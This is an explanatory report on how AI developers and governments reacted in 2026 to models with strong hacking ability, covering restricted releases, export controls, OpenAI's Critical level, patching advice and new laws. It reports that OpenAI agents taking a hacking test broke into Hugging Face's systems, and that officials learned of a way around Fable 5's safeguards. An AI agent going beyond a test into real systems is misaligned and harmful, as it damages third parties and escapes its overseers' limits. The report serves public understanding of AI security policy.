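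Faster patching depends least on forecasts, because it also protects against human attackers and older AI. IAPS cites data in which the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours by April 2026. The data cover only flaws that attackers are known to have exploited or that someone has written an exploit for, so they don't mean that attackers use every flaw within a day. They may also exaggerate the fall, because if flaws are grouped by disclosure date, the 2026 average leaves out slow exploits that haven't happened yet. But even the 2025 average of 23 days is much shorter than a three-month patching cycle.

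The NCSC wants organisations to deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days", according to Infosecurity Magazine. Many can't do that for every machine. Where they can't, the agency recommends removing internet access from systems that don't need it, and replacing or taking offline any internet-facing system that staff can't scan, patch or monitor. Help Net Security reports that until organisations do so, they should assume an attacker may already be inside.

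## How quickly did developers and governments respond in 2026?

The NCSC gave that advice on 1 December 2026, almost eight months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. By then, developers had restricted their strongest models and paused some training, and the US government had imposed and then lifted an emergency ban. New laws in New York and Illinois had not yet taken effect. The table counts days from Anthropic's announcement on 7 April.

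| Date | Kind | Event | Days since 7 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Capability, developer | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and limits it to selected organisations | 0 |
| 23 April | Capability | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 to paying ChatGPT users | 16 |
| April | Government | AISI reports that Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones | 23 at most |
| 2 June | Developer | Anthropic offers Mythos Preview to about 150 more organisations | 56 |
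| 2 June | Government | President Trump signs an order on testing frontier models | 56 |
| 9 June | Capability, developer | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards | 63 |
| 12 June | Government | US export controls take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline | 66 |
| June | Government | The Five Eyes intelligence alliance warns about AI and hacking | 55 to 84 |
| 30 June | Government | The US lifts the export controls | 84 |
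| 1 August | Government | Deadline for the tests in Trump's order | 116 |
| 2 August | Government | The EU can start enforcing its rules for general-purpose AI models | 117 |
| 7 August | Developer | OpenAI warns that GPT-6 Astra may be at its Critical cyber level | 122 |
| 1 September | Developer | OpenAI confirms the Critical level | 147 |
| 3 September | Capability | OpenAI begins releasing GPT-6 Astra | 149 |
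| 29 September | Government, developer | Six technology companies sign a voluntary White House accord | 175 |
| 6 October | Developer | Anthropic opens its restricted models to applications from security teams | 182 |
| 1 December | Government | AISI reports the Zero Energy results, and the NCSC tells organisations to patch within hours | 238 |
| 1 January 2027 | Government | New York's law takes effect | 269 |
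| 2028 | Government | Audits begin under a law that Illinois enacted in July 2026 | 634 or more |

Counting from 7 April makes Anthropic look faster than it was, because the company chose that date. Anthropic said many of its partners had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks. A developer can prepare its response before disclosing a new capability, while most governments learn about it when the public does. US officials had some notice, however, because Anthropic had been discussing the model with them.

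### Restricted access as a release policy

Anthropic said at the launch of Project Glasswing that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It said it would develop safeguards, test them on a less dangerous Opus model, and eventually release Mythos-class models to everyone. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, the software developer Simon Willison called this a reasonable trade-off because it gave trusted teams extra time.

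The June expansion addressed part of IAPS's complaint that the first group left out important defenders. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the new members included organisations in power, water, healthcare and communications, from more than 15 countries. This brought the total to about 200 members, though Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. But many others depend on these members. Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

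In the same post, the company said that general release would need highly robust safeguards, that it had not yet built them, and that it knew of no other developer that had. It released Fable 5 to the public seven days later. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly Anthropic had gone from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to offering a public version.

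One possible explanation is that Anthropic gave up precision. According to the June post, the difficulty was making safeguards strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough not to hinder defenders. Fable 5's safeguards could be strong but imprecise because the model sends many hacking requests to a weaker one, and the defenders who already had Mythos Preview could use Mythos 5 instead. But the two statements were only a week apart, so the company must have been close to a decision when it wrote the first.

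On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off both new models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that to comply, the company had to disable both models for every customer. The government's letter gave no details, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around the models' safeguards.

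Anthropic took six months to replace its invited group of about 50 organisations with an application scheme open to any qualifying security team, which was in place by October. Security professionals can now apply for one of three levels of access, and Glasswing's members move to the "Specialized Access" level.

### How much time did the restriction buy?

GPT-5.5 came out 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. But the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave its partners was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, so the partners kept part of their head start.

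Fable 5, a model of the same class, became available to the public after 63 days, with much of its hacking ability blocked. GPT-6 Astra arrived after 149 days with similar limits. The head start ended only for attackers who can get past the safeguards, and for them it ended in June, except for the 18 days when the export controls were in force.

Attackers gain most when they can run an equally capable model without any safeguards. If open-weight models had kept to the four-to-seven-month lag that AISI measured, one would have matched Mythos Preview between early August and early November. IAPS projected that Chinese models would reach Mythos Preview's level by November or sooner. In June, Anthropic estimated that many other companies would have such models within six to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. Kimi K3's weaker results suggest that the August date was too early.

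Anthropic could control only its own release. If OpenAI had released an equally capable model without safeguards on 23 April, Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview would have delayed public access to that level of capability by 16 days, however long they stayed in place. The delay was longer in practice because OpenAI also limited what the public could do with its models.

### OpenAI's Critical level

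OpenAI wrote its rules for dangerous models before it had a model like Astra. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, even if the company never plans to release it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity:

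- It can find unknown flaws of every severity and write working exploits for them, in many well-protected critical systems, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish when someone gives it only a broad goal.

OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026. On 6 August it concluded that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, and it announced this the next day. It also paused internal work on Astra where that work didn't meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring the model's reasoning for signs of risky actions.

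OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence that settled the question. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspected that some of the answers had been in the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. On this test, Astra ran its own code on the target far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and it used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

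OpenAI began releasing Astra 27 days after its first warning. By then the model refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of attempts to get forbidden hacking help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But attackers can rephrase a request and try again. If each of ten attempts had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, there would be a 59% chance that at least one succeeded. Refusals therefore can't be the only safeguard, and OpenAI has other defences, including automatic filters and stricter limits on high-risk accounts.

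Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned these protections might also stop ordinary users from doing legitimate tasks, including work unrelated to security. At first, only a small group of testers could use the most advanced hacking features.

The framework was only part of the reason for the slowdown. Earlier in the summer, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back its largest run until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the break-in and the early findings about Astra as reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards. Astra wasn't involved in the break-in, so OpenAI might have slowed down less if the break-in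 hadn't happened.

OpenAI also decided for itself that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough. Outsiders can use the published definition of Critical to question the first decision. The second is harder to question because the framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which leaves a lot to the company's judgement.

### A voluntary order and a sudden ban

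Trump's order of 2 June created a voluntary system under which developers would give the government early access to models with advanced hacking skills. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) puts the access period at up to 30 days before a wider release. An earlier draft had allowed up to 90, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Thirty days is enough to run existing tests, since even GPT-6 Astra's attempts at Zero Energy typically took less than two days each. But building a test of that kind took AISI five months, so 30 days is far too short to develop a new one.

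The order gave officials 60 days to set up a classified process for deciding which models it covers. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* notes that the voluntary framework was due in the same period. It is unclear whether officials met the 1 August deadline. Because the process is classified, a test could be in use without outsiders knowing.

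In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, Vinh Nguyen called the definition of a covered model the order's most important provision and the most difficult to carry out. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) described one reason for the difficulty. The security company Armadin said its agents had beaten every public hacking test within four weeks. A threshold set on a saturated test would cover nearly every new model or none of them.

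The government used existing powers for the fastest binding measure of the year. It imposed export controls three days after Fable 5's release, and they took effect at once. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted them on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a fragile truce.

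The ban shows that standing powers are both useful and dangerous. Officials could act within days because they didn't need a new law. But they used a power designed to control who receives a technology, and it cut off American customers as well as foreign ones. Defenders also lost Mythos 5, though they could still use Mythos Preview because the directive didn't cover older models. A government preview might have uncovered the problem before release, but Fable 5 came out a week after Trump signed the order, long before the preview system was due.

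### Warnings and advice

Martin reports that the Five Eyes, an alliance of the intelligence agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned in June that AI could transform cyberattack and defence within months rather than years. The first of the autumn attacks that officials blamed on AI came about four months later. That timing fits the warning, but officials have published too little about the attackers' use of AI to confirm that the warning was right.

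Britain's AISI also reacted quickly to Mythos Preview, publishing its results in April, within weeks of the model's announcement. It took longer to publish its work on GPT-6 Astra, announcing the Zero Energy results 89 days after OpenAI began releasing the model. The NCSC responded to that announcement the same day, about three months after the release began, by publishing *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

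In that post Peter Haigh warned that it was possible, and "perhaps" likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own, according to Help Net Security. His advice included using passkeys, testing backups and practising responses to attacks. According to Infosecurity Magazine, he acknowledged that the necessary tools and standards "already exist" and that only the urgency is new. An agency can repeat existing advice in a day, but the organisations that receive it may need months to find forgotten servers or replace old equipment.

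The NCSC is also building Cyber Shield, a system of AI agents that will find and repair weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure. Martin reports that making such agents safe enough to act on their own is an unsolved problem, so Cyber Shield can't yet replace that slower work.

### Laws on a slower schedule

Some laws did take effect in 2026, because legislators had passed them before anyone knew about Mythos Preview. The EU's AI Act of 2024 provided the enforcement powers that began on 2 August, and another EU law from the same year introduced the duties to report vulnerabilities that began in September. The powers and duties both began within six months of April, but their timing was unrelated to Mythos Preview.

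New York's governor first signed the state's law in December 2025, so it wasn't a reaction to Mythos Preview either. Illinois enacted its audit law three months after the model's announcement, but the bill may have been in preparation long before then, so the signing date alone doesn't show whether the model influenced it. The White House accord, in which companies promised internal controls and outside auditors, took less than six months from April, but no court can enforce it.

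Models may improve a lot before these state rules take effect. If the length of hacking task they can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, it will grow nearly fourfold from 7 April 2026 to the day New York's law takes effect, and more than twentyfold by the start of 2028, when Illinois's audits begin. OpenAI has already released GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra since GPT-5.5.

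A law can still work for models released after legislators wrote it. Auditors in 2028 can examine whatever models a company has then and check whether the company keeps its own safety promises. But they can't undo the release of an open-weight model in 2027.

### Did institutions adapt in time?

There is a good case that developers and governments responded quickly. Most of the quick responses depended on preparations made before April. OpenAI had defined its Critical level more than a year before a model reached it. AISI already had simulated networks, staff and early access to models, and it had shortened its estimate of the doubling time in February. The NCSC already knew which protections mattered. Anthropic also told the public about a dangerous capability before releasing it widely, which gave defenders a chance to prepare. By 22 September, software makers were issuing patches at record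 rates, and no comparable rise in attacks had appeared.

The opposing case starts with AISI, which was better placed than almost anyone to see the advance coming. Engadget reports that its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected Zero Energy to last "a lot longer". If AISI misjudged the pace, a hospital or a small water company had little chance of predicting it correctly. The quick responses also left important decisions to the companies, and the strongest government intervention was a ban that officials withdrew after 18 days. Public reporting doesn't show whether they withdrew it because Anthropic had fixed the problem or because the ban's drawbacks were too great.

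The case that developers and governments responded quickly is strongest for work that one organisation could do alone, such as testing a model, restricting access to it or publishing a warning, which took days or weeks. It is much weaker for repairs that thousands of organisations must make and for rules that companies must obey. Anthropic recognised in June that checking and patching flaws had become the bottleneck, yet by November maintainers had fixed very few of the flaws found by its scan of open-source software.

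Governments may have little time to catch up. AISI said in December that it had no evidence that the acceleration in hacking ability would slow, according to The Jakarta Post. The day before the Zero Energy announcement, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said AI had reached a "tipping point". He promised to put it at the top of the agenda when Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and he hopes for a global agreement. The NCSC expects open models to match GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability also in 2027.
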